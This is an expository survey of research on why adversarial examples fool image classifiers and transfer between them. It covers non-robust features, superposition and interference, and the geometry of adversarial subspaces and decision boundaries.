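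### What the perturbations must contain

The new network was never trained on a correctly labelled cat, except by chance in the random set, yet it recognises cats in unaltered photographs. The features it learned to associate with "cat" must therefore be present both in the perturbations that pushed other pictures towards "cat" and in natural pictures of cats.

Engstrom and colleagues contrast this with a world in which adversarial examples are only defects. Suppose a network relies heavily on a pattern that happened to fit its training pictures but doesn't predict the class of new ones. Attacks would exploit the pattern, and a second network trained on the attacked pictures would learn it too. The second network would then fail on clean test pictures, where the pattern is useless.

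This result is a problem for explanations based only on overfitting, such as the tilted boundaries of Tanay and Griffin. It also limits what the leftover initial weights can explain. If natural pictures don't vary in some direction, learning to read the class from that direction doesn't help a network classify them. But the result fits well with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more examples. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, a learner that discards non-robust features gets less information from each picture.

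The experiment shows that fixing overfitting and similar defects would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because training a defect-free network for accuracy alone would still reward the use of fragile patterns. It doesn't show that all adversarial examples contain useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues said that other causes could also produce them. It also doesn't measure how much of a standard network's accuracy comes from non-robust features, because the 43.7% figure comes from a network that had to learn from contradictory evidence, with only the patterns that PGD happened to add.

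### Shared features as a cause of transfer

If fragile patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and an attack that adds such a pattern will fool all the networks that use it. The networks only need to respond in the same way to some of the same patterns. Their weights and even their gradients don't need to be similar, and the gradients of large image classifiers aren't.

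Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the next-class set built from a ResNet-50 and recorded its accuracy on clean test pictures. They also measured how often adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often.

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence is a correlation across only five architectures and one source network. An architecture might do well on the relabelled set and be easy to fool because it learns any faint pattern easily, whether or not it normally uses the same features as a ResNet-50.

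### Attacks that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical commenters had independently rebuilt the relabelled sets and obtained the effect, one of them with both L2 and L-infinity attacks. Crawford and colleagues reproduced it in 2026, reaching 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets on CIFAR-10. Most of the argument has therefore been about what the result means.

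Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool a network without adding anything useful. As Crawford and colleagues describe his method, the attack looks for a nearby picture x′ that makes this sum small:

loss(f₀(x′), t) + loss(F(x′), y)

Here f₀ is the network under attack, t is the target class, F is the average output of several other networks trained in the same way, and y is the true class. The attack has to make f₀ predict t while the other networks still predict y. Nakkiran labelled these pictures with their target classes and trained a new network on them. This time, the new network did not learn to classify clean pictures.

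He also constructed a task whose data contain no non-robust features. According to Engstrom and colleagues, networks trained on it have adversarial examples if the labels contain errors or the network overfits, and are robust otherwise.

These experiments prove that a network can have adversarial examples that are only defects, which the debate calls bugs. Engstrom and colleagues agreed and replied that they had never meant to rule this out. They also added Nakkiran's attacks to their comparison of architectures. An attack whose examples don't transfer, and from which a new network learns little, fell close to the existing trend line. This supports their account of transfer. When the search for adversarial examples has to avoid every pattern that other networks respond to, the examples it finds contain little that a new network can learn.

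### Small leaks and borrowed labels

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined another way a network might learn from the relabelled sets. The replies illustrate it with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. If the labels are assigned at random, the feature is uncorrelated with them before the attack. The attack moves each picture's feature 0.1 towards its assigned label, so the average product of feature and label becomes 0.1. A network can learn this weak correlation during training, and on clean pictures the same feature separates cats from dogs perfectly.

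Goh found that such leakage contributes a little to the result with random targets, but found no evidence that it affects the next-class set. The results differ because, if every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the attack changes the average product only from −1 to −0.9, so a network that uses the feature learns it backwards. Leakage may also explain why a new network trained with perturbations from an adversarially trained network still reached 25.2% accuracy when the targets were random.

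A separate comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), showed that the formal definition of these features covers more than the experiment tests. The sum of a useful robust feature and a fragile one that predicts nothing can count as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but replied that such mixtures can't produce the next-class result, because the attack would reverse only the fragile part and the new network would connect the robust part with the wrong class.

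Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from other wrongly labelled data. He trained some only on another model's mistakes, and others on unrelated pictures with the labels a model had given them. Both groups learned to classify the real test set. One network trained on pictures of clothing learned to recognise handwritten digits. The relabelled sets may therefore just copy the first network's knowledge into the second.

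Engstrom and colleagues largely accepted this description. A network that has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the same association from that mistake. Engstrom and colleagues argue that this copying works only because the first network's features predict the class of natural pictures. This seems right, but Wallace's experiments show that labels that look absurd to a person can contain a lot of information when a competent model chose them. The more surprising finding, from Ilyas and colleagues, is that a tiny perturbation can hold enough of this information to outweigh the visible content.

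Two other comments dealt with what networks detect that people don't. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described networks that classify pictures from their high-frequency components alone, the fine detail left after broad shapes and shading are removed. They regarded fragility to small perturbations as one case of a wider reliance on superficial correlations. Reiichiro Nakano found that style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, gives results people find more natural when it matches the features of adversarially trained networks.

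### A geometric reading

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelled set without appealing to fragile features. In their picture, the decision boundary stays close to the sheet of natural images. In their two-class version, the first network's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the guacamoles. The attack moves every cat down by 2ε and every guacamole up by 2ε, and swaps their labels. They argue that a second network first places its boundary close to this displaced sheet, then bends it by ε to fit the labels. The boundary ends up ε above the displaced cats, which is ε below the original cats, so unaltered cats are on the correct side.

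They say that this reading need not contradict the account of Ilyas and colleagues. It shows how displaced pictures could reproduce the first boundary, but this requires the second network's boundary to follow the displaced sheet closely. A flat boundary at the original height would also separate the displaced cats from the displaced guacamoles, with twice the margin, and unaltered pictures would lie exactly on it.

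The result is harder still to explain with the ten classes of the actual experiment. With only two classes, a picture on the far side of the guacamole boundary must be a cat. On CIFAR-10, a network that has learned to label displaced cats "deer" can at most rule out "deer" for an undisplaced cat. To answer "cat", it has to detect something that real cats share with the birds that the attack pushed towards "cat", and such a shared property is very close to a feature.

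### Learning without labels

*Distill*'s commenters mostly accepted that the patterns predict labels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses, from a philosophical perspective, whether the patterns are also real properties of the things in the pictures. People may miss them only because human vision is less acute than a network's, or because we can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image.

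Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a real feature should help under many kinds of training, while a pattern that helps only in supervised classification is more like a shortcut. To test this, they built robust and non-robust training sets by matching hidden-layer values, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on them with and without labels. They used three methods without labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture as a pair, masked-image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the resulting features to measure how much information about the class they contained.

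For Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the table gives each accuracy as a fraction of the same method's accuracy with natural pictures.

| Training method | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

On CIFAR-10 the gap under contrastive learning is smaller, at 0.791 against 0.433. Li and colleagues also found that attacks made under one kind of training rarely fool networks trained under another. Sharing the same data therefore isn't enough for attacks to transfer, because what a network is trained to do also affects which patterns it uses.

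Li and colleagues also conclude that non-robust features are not truly useful, which goes further than the evidence. Training without labels doesn't reward a network for preserving a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting the label, so the network will tend to represent the rest of the picture instead. The poor results therefore show that these methods miss the pattern in the constructed pictures, but they don't show that natural pictures lack it. Li and colleagues compare the patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures so that a network will connect it with a class. But the networks of Ilyas and colleagues still succeed on clean test pictures, which contain no planted marks.

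### Sorting features from bugs

Crawford and colleagues estimate how common each of the two kinds of adversarial example is, using four extra networks with the same architecture and training as the one under attack but different random initial weights. They average the four networks' class probabilities and measure how far the attack moves that average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then divide by the typical distance between clean pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the attack changes the other networks' average prediction as much as a real change of class would, while a result near 0 means that it has exploited a weakness of one particular network.

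The table shows the share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.1, which we can read as the share of bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| Network | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
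| Standard training on the robust set | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% |
| Adversarial training | – | 42.8% | 36.6% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on a standard network also shifts the other networks' outputs, but many attacks with smaller budgets do not. This fits the digit experiments of 2013, where enlarging a perturbation made it transfer much better.

The bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% went back to the true class. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation removes many bugs but doesn't make the features harder to alter. With or without it, an attacker needs to change each pixel value by up to 0.013 on average, or about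 three brightness steps, to alter a network's features, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

The method classifies an attack as feature-based because the attack affects other networks, so its results can't be independent evidence that features cause transfer. Four networks with the same architecture and training pictures might also share a defect unrelated to natural data. The best support for the measure is Nakkiran's finding that attacks built to score low on it also teach a new network much less.

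### Medical scans

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images, including CT scans, ultrasound and tissue slides. They changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. A network trained only on the altered and relabelled images reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where chance is 50%.

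Random targets allow the kind of leakage Goh described, so the tissue result may not be due to non-robust features alone. The pneumonia result is more secure because there are only two classes. An attack that changes the network's prediction has only one possible target, so the experiment is equivalent to swapping every label.

The medical images also show that such features stop helping when images are corrupted in ordinary ways, such as by blur, noise or contrast changes. On unaltered tissue slides, a standard network had 88.55% balanced accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 76.08%. After corruption, the standard network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. The gap after corruption was wider on retinal scans, where the standard network had 27.72% and the adversarially trained one 60.90%. Mouton and colleagues did not train the standard networks on corrupted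 images, and doing so might have reduced the difference. Still, it seems that a poor scanner or file compression can easily destroy the patterns that an attacker can reverse.

### Natural pictures that mislead

A feature that predicts the label on average can still point to the wrong label in a particular picture. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among the 50,000 unaltered validation pictures of ImageNet. On 2,140 of them (4.3%), a standard ResNet-50 was wrong and an adversarially trained one was right. The reverse was true on 5,002. This is roughly what we would expect if fragile features help more often than they hurt.

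To test whether fine detail was misleading the standard network, Zhang and colleagues removed the high-frequency components from the 2,140 pictures. The network then classified 31.8% of them correctly. But when they transplanted this detail into pictures that both networks had classified correctly, the standard network repeated its wrong answer for the donor picture in only 0.17% of cases. The effect evidently depends on how the detail lines up with the rest of the picture, not on the detail alone.

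Part of the recovery probably comes from how the pictures were chosen. The standard network got all 2,140 wrong by definition, so changing its answers could only raise its score. Cropping 2% from the edges, for example, took 738 pictures out of the group and brought in 873 others. Any two networks of similar accuracy also disagree about some pictures, whether or not one of them is robust.

The groups also differ greatly between architectures. When Zhang and colleagues compared two architectures, typically less than 15% of the pictures in at least one group were in both. If fragile patterns were simply properties of the data that every network learned alike, they should mislead different networks on more of the same pictures.

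## Interference when features outnumber dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, uses the 512 values in its last hidden layer to score the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the directions for some classes must overlap. Stevinson and colleagues argue that such overlaps are enough to make a network vulnerable, and that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Their account concerns how a network stores what it has detected, unlike that of Ilyas and colleagues, which concerned patterns in the images.

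### Superposition and interference

In this account, a feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's activations are

h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, summed over all features

A layer stores its features in superposition if there are more of them than it has dimensions, but later layers can still recover each strength approximately. The simplest way to read feature j is to take the dot product of h with its direction:

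vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over the other features

The sum on the right is interference. It is zero if the directions are orthogonal, but they can't all be orthogonal when there are more features than dimensions.

Interference does little harm on natural inputs if the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input. A ReLU with a negative bias can then remove the little interference that occurs. But an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions, so that a typical overlap is at least 0.2. Three features at full strength shift the reading of an absent feature by about 0.35 if the signs of their overlaps are random. An attacker who changes all 99 other features by 0.05 each, with every sign chosen to match the overlap, shifts that reading by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1, as if the absent feature were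 fully present. This change has an L2 norm of 0.5. If the directions were orthogonal, the same shift would need a norm of 1.

As in a linear classifier, small contributions add up, but here they come from features unrelated to the one under attack. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that in small artificial networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

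### A task with known features

The features in a trained network are usually unknown. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the final layer of a classifier, which computes the score of class c as w_c·h, where h is the layer's input. The weight vector w_c is the direction in h that represents evidence for class c.

In one synthetic task, each class has its own group of input values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose values have the largest total, so we can recompute it after any change to the input and count only the attacks that don't change the true class.

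The network first compresses the input x to h = Ex, where the matrix E is the encoder and h has fewer dimensions than there are classes. It then computes the scores from h. These networks were more than 95% accurate.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score of class k relative to that of class j. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the two scores by

(w_k − w_j)·Eδ = δ·Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

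where Eᵀ is the transpose of E. For a given L2 norm, a dot product with a fixed vector is largest when δ points the same way as that vector, so the best perturbation is

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

After training, the columns of E that carry evidence for class i point in nearly the same direction as wᵢ. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ·(w_k − w_j). If the class vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, this change is zero for every class except j and k.

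### Five classes in a plane

Suppose h has two dimensions and the network spaces five class directions 72° apart around a circle. The table gives wᵢ·(w₁ − w₀), the relative change to each class's evidence in an attack from class 0 to class 1.

| Arrangement | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes in a plane | −0.69 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |
| Five orthogonal classes | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

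In the plane, the attack mostly changes the evidence for classes 2 and 4, which are neither its source nor its target. Class 1 lies between classes 0 and 2, so adding evidence for class 2 moves h away from class 0 and towards class 1. Removing evidence for class 4 has the same effect.

Suppose an input has evidence of 0.9 for class 0 and 0.4 for each of the others. A perturbation one tenth the size of the first row, with an L2 norm of 0.19, changes the five values to 0.83, 0.47, 0.51, 0.40 and 0.29. Class 0 still has clearly the most evidence, but the network now gives classes 0 and 1 the same score, and any further change in this direction changes its answer to class 1. If the classes were orthogonal, the attacker would have to change the evidence for classes 0 and 1 to 0.65 each, which takes a perturbation with a norm of 0.35. At that point the true class changes too, so the result is not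 an adversarial example.

### Testing the prediction

Stevinson and colleagues attacked the trained networks with PGD and compared the resulting perturbations with the formula's predictions. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine similarity of about 0. Adding a ReLU after the final layer hardly changed the match for the two larger networks. An attack that uses no gradients matched the predictions less well, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 for 90 classes.

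This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The formula is the gradient of the score difference in a linear network, so an attack that follows the gradient should match it however the class directions are arranged. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The experiments that varied the compression are more informative. When h had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. When the researchers forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to the rest, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

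They also varied the number of classes while keeping the width of h fixed. The table gives robust accuracy for an L2 budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h has 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| h has 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Some of the decline may come from the number of classes rather than from superposition. With more classes, the two largest totals tend to be closer together, so a perturbation of fixed size can more easily reverse their order. This may be why robust accuracy is lower for five uncompressed classes than for two. But the number of classes can't explain most of the decline, because robust accuracy is 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% for eight classes in two dimensions.

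### Shared arrangements and transfer

The best perturbation depends on how the class directions lie relative to one another, not on which way the whole arrangement faces. If a second network's encoder and class directions are those of the first, rotated by a matrix Q, its best perturbation is

(QE)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = EᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

since QᵀQ is the identity for any rotation. The two networks may have completely different weights and still be vulnerable to exactly the same change.

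If a second network arranges the five classes around its circle in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, the perturbation from the example doesn't change h, because the contributions of the five classes cancel exactly. If we triple the perturbation, class 2 has the most evidence, with 0.74 against 0.69 for class 0, but the second network still outputs class 0. This is an invariance error on the same kind of change that causes a sensitivity error in the first network. Both errors come from compressing five totals into two numbers, which exaggerates some changes and erases others.

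Stevinson and colleagues proposed that separate networks arrive at the same arrangement because training places features so that those that often occur together interfere less. They tested this with three kinds of data: one with independent input values, one with classes in pairs whose inputs tended to be active together, and one with classes in a cycle where neighbours tended to be active together. For each kind, they compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights. The similarity figures are correlations between the networks' patterns of overlap, for six classes in two dimensions.

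| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Within pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Around a cycle of all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

This experiment tests the suspected cause of transfer by changing it and observing the effect, whereas much of the earlier evidence consisted of correlations among a few architectures. Interference also accounts for partial transfer, since the data may determine only part of how features are arranged.

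### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, networks that process a picture as small patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the gradients at the picture to measure how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score. They compared these effects with w_c·(w_t − w_s), the effect on class c that the final layer predicts for an attack from class s to class t. They left out s and t because those would have matched automatically. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

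The table shows results for four bottleneck widths. The corrupted pictures have ordinary damage such as blur or noise. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

| Bottleneck dimensions (for ten classes) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
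| Accuracy on clean pictures | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 50.2% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as the theory predicts, and the same trend appeared on three other image collections. But some of this fall would occur in any network with a linear final layer. A small perturbation changes the score of class c by w_c·Δh, where Δh is the resulting change in the bottleneck's values. The measured and predicted effects therefore use the same class directions, and they match if Δh lines up with w_t − w_s, which is more likely in fewer dimensions. Even a random Δh that favoured class t over class s would have an average cosine with w_t − w_s of 0.64 in two dimensions, but only 0.26 in ten. When the class directions are nearly orthogonal, the predicted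 effects on other classes are also close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate.

The correlation thus describes which classes an attack disturbs. It doesn't measure how easily the attack succeeds.

The highest correlation also comes from a network that misclassifies more than 40% of clean pictures. But the pattern isn't a by-product of poor accuracy, because a ResNet-50 with the same two-dimensional bottleneck kept 94.5% clean accuracy and still had a correlation of 0.80. Interference can therefore shape attacks on an accurate classifier.

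### Vulnerability without a tight bottleneck

Accuracy on attacked pictures is low and hardly depends on the width of the bottleneck, whereas accuracy on corrupted pictures falls together with clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues take this difference as evidence that low capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability.

The same results count against superposition as the main cause. As the bottleneck widens from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions falls to a fifth of its original size, yet the attack removes 85% of the correct answers in the widest network, compared with 80% in the narrowest. In the artificial task, successful attacks disappeared when there was a dimension for every class, but in the vision transformer they remained about as common as before. A smaller perturbation limit might reveal some benefit from the extra width, since accuracy is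 already close to its floor at 2/255. Even so, overlap between the class directions can't be the reason the widest network is so fragile.

Most CIFAR-10 classifiers are even wider. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 values in its last hidden layer for only ten classes, and the one Ilyas and colleagues trained had no robust accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5.

A wide layer may still use few of its dimensions. To test whether this brings interference back, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers without a bottleneck, using different amounts of weight decay. The final representation had 384 dimensions, but 29 directions captured 95% of the variation with a weight-decay setting of 0.1, and six did with a setting of 2.0. The correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers infer that standard regularisation may inadvertently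 create vulnerabilities. But these results again concern the pattern of the attacks, not their success, and the predicted pattern was weak at 0.1, the setting used in the bottleneck experiments.

This explanation of transfer is also less certain for accurate networks. Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 from different random weights developed similar patterns of overlap. The researchers attribute this to the networks having trouble with the same classes, because classes they tend to confuse, such as cats and dogs, end up close together. When training instead started from a network already trained on millions of other pictures, accuracy was close to 100%, and the classes settled in a different order each time. Attacks on such networks might still transfer, but a shared arrangement of class directions couldn't be the reason.

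Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and suggest that it may be a secondary cause when capacity isn't scarce. Their results on an artificial task support the claim that it is sufficient. In image classifiers, superposition could still matter in earlier layers, where a network may store far more features than it has classes. These features have no labels, and their directions can't be read from the final weights.

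### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make a stronger claim, that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They first worked with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them:

x′ = max(Wᵀ(Wx) + b, 0)

These networks reconstruct their input x rather than classify it, so an attack here is a change to x that makes the reconstruction as bad as possible. The change could be at most 10% as long as the average input.

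The researchers controlled the amount of superposition by changing how sparse the features were. When features rarely occur together, interference causes less error on average, so networks learn to represent more features in the same number of dimensions. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. When they repeated the attack from *Toy Models of Superposition*, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

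Vulnerability to a gradient attack dropped temporarily when the features settled into pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The paper doesn't explain this drop, but the ReLU may be responsible. Each feature in a pair overlaps only with its opposite, and the ReLU sets the resulting negative reading to zero. If so, vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

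The reverse experiment changed robustness by training networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard networks at the same sparsity. In one pair examined closely, the standard network had twice the average interference of the robust one. The robust networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of features also affects robustness.

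*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network stops representing non-robust features and so has fewer to store. Elimadi used the same kind of network but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6, making them strong, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2, making them weak. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, standard training kept all 100 features.

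The result is very clean, but the design nearly guarantees it. The strong features determine the length of the input and therefore the attacker's budget, which was again 10% of the average length. At the highest sparsity tested, the budget is about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can change a weak feature by more than four times its maximum value, so keeping it would help the network little. With features of equal strength, adversarially trained networks also dropped more of them at these sparsity levels. But when features were present in at most 2% of inputs, both kinds of network kept them all.

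To test this idea in real image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a long learned list. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of a standard ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. However, a robust network's activations might vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

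They also found that PGD examples activated an average of 351 of the autoencoder's directions in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for clean pictures. This is consistent with an attack that exploits many interfering features, but it might also mean that an autoencoder needs more directions to describe unusual activations.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition and found that it often does the opposite. They used sparse autoencoders as well, but calculated an effective number of features from how evenly the activation was spread over the learned directions. If p_i is direction i's share of the total activation, this number is

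F = exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i )

F is 1,000 when a thousand directions have equal shares, and lower when a few directions dominate. In small artificial networks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

On two-class tasks, adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features. On ten-class tasks, it cut the number by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. This gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

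Bereska and colleagues conclude that robust training adds features when a network has ample capacity and removes them when capacity is scarce. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 networks had to learn the much harder ImageNet task. This conclusion still contradicts the simple prediction, because a network can become more robust while storing more features in the same number of dimensions.

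Neither estimate measures interference directly. An autoencoder may split one feature into several, which inflates the count, and a count of features doesn't show how much their directions overlap. A robust network could hold more features and still be harder to attack if their arrangement let fewer small changes add up. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question how common attacks through interference are in ordinary deep networks.

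## Why attacks carry over between image classifiers

An attacker who builds a perturbation on one network doesn't know where another network's boundary lies. The explanations so far attribute transfer to similar weights, predictive patterns in the data, a shared arrangement of features, or boundaries that follow the same data manifold. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much two models share. They counted the independent directions that lead from an input to an error, tested how many also work on a second model, and measured the distance between the two models' boundaries.

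### Counting the directions that fool a model

Suppose an attack has to raise the loss by γ to cause an error, and its L2 norm may be at most ε. If the loss is nearly linear around the input, with gradient g, the shortest successful perturbation follows the gradient and has length γ/‖g‖. A longer perturbation can point elsewhere and still succeed. One of length ε needs a cosine with the gradient of at least

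α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest possible number of such perturbations at right angles to one another is

k = 1/α², rounded down

or the number of input values, if that is smaller. The squared cosines between g and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so k directions with cosines of at least α require kα² ≤ 1. To construct such a set, turn a k-dimensional cube until its main diagonal lies along the gradient. The cube's k edges are orthogonal, and each has a cosine of 1/√k with the diagonal.

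α is the shortest successful length divided by the budget, so a budget of twice that length gives four orthogonal directions, and a budget of five times that length gives 25.

They applied this construction to a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, with an L2 budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. On average, 44 orthogonal perturbations fooled the source network, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper target network. For the most vulnerable digits, more than 200 perturbations fooled the source. The figure of 25 depends on the budget. In a linear model, halving the budget would leave a quarter as many perturbations.

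Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. In a nearly linear model, reversing an adversarial perturbation lowers the loss, so these mixtures presumably gave every direction a positive weight. Any such mixture is aligned with the gradient at least as closely as the individual directions are. The adversarial inputs therefore form a wide cone around the gradient rather than filling a whole 25-dimensional space.

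Convolutional networks shared fewer adversarial directions. About 15 directions fooled the source network and only two of these also fooled the target, although a single gradient step transferred 68% of the time. For a malware detector that checks 1,000 yes-or-no properties of a program, the researchers found an average of 42 separate groups of up to ten properties that fooled the source when altered. Of these groups, 22 also fooled the target. Altering ten properties at random caused no extra errors.

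### Why the cones overlap

The width of the cone of adversarial directions around each model's gradient explains the overlap between models better than the number of dimensions does. If the budget is five times the shortest successful attack on each of two nearly linear models, each cone extends 78° from its gradient. The cones then overlap unless the gradients point more than 156° apart, so some perturbation fools both models even if their gradients are orthogonal. Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that adversarial subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect, but two randomly placed 44-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional space of digit images almost certainly meet only at the origin, so dimension alone can't explain the overlap.

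An attacker who knows only the source classifier still has to find that overlap. A perturbation along the source's gradient fools the target only if the angle between the two classifiers' gradients is at most 78°, a cosine of at least 0.2. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixel values typically have a cosine of 0.036. Transfer therefore requires the gradients to be far more aligned than they would be by chance, but they can still point in quite different directions.

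Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, applied the estimate given earlier for nearly linear targets to the loss. For an L2 attack of length ε along the source's gradient,

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos(g_S, g_T)

where g_S and g_T are the gradients of the source and target. The length of g_T is the target's sensitivity, and the cosine is called gradient alignment. Demontis and colleagues also found that sources with a smoother, more stable loss tend to produce attacks that transfer better. A search on a jagged loss can end at a peak that exists only in the source.

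### The distance between two boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. Starting from a test digit, they moved in a fixed direction in steps of 0.05 until the first model's answer changed, then did the same with the second model. The difference between the two lengths is the distance between the boundaries in that direction. They tested directions towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest digit of another class, and towards a random input that the model put in a different class.

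For most pairs of models, the two decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit in every direction tested. In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit and 0.32 from a second network's boundary. A perturbation about 20% longer than the shortest successful one would therefore typically cross both boundaries, which would explain why enlarged perturbations transferred better in the 2013 digit experiments. Logistic regression and a neural network also had similar boundaries. The gaps between boundaries were much larger for attacks built on a support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to its separate classifier for each digit.

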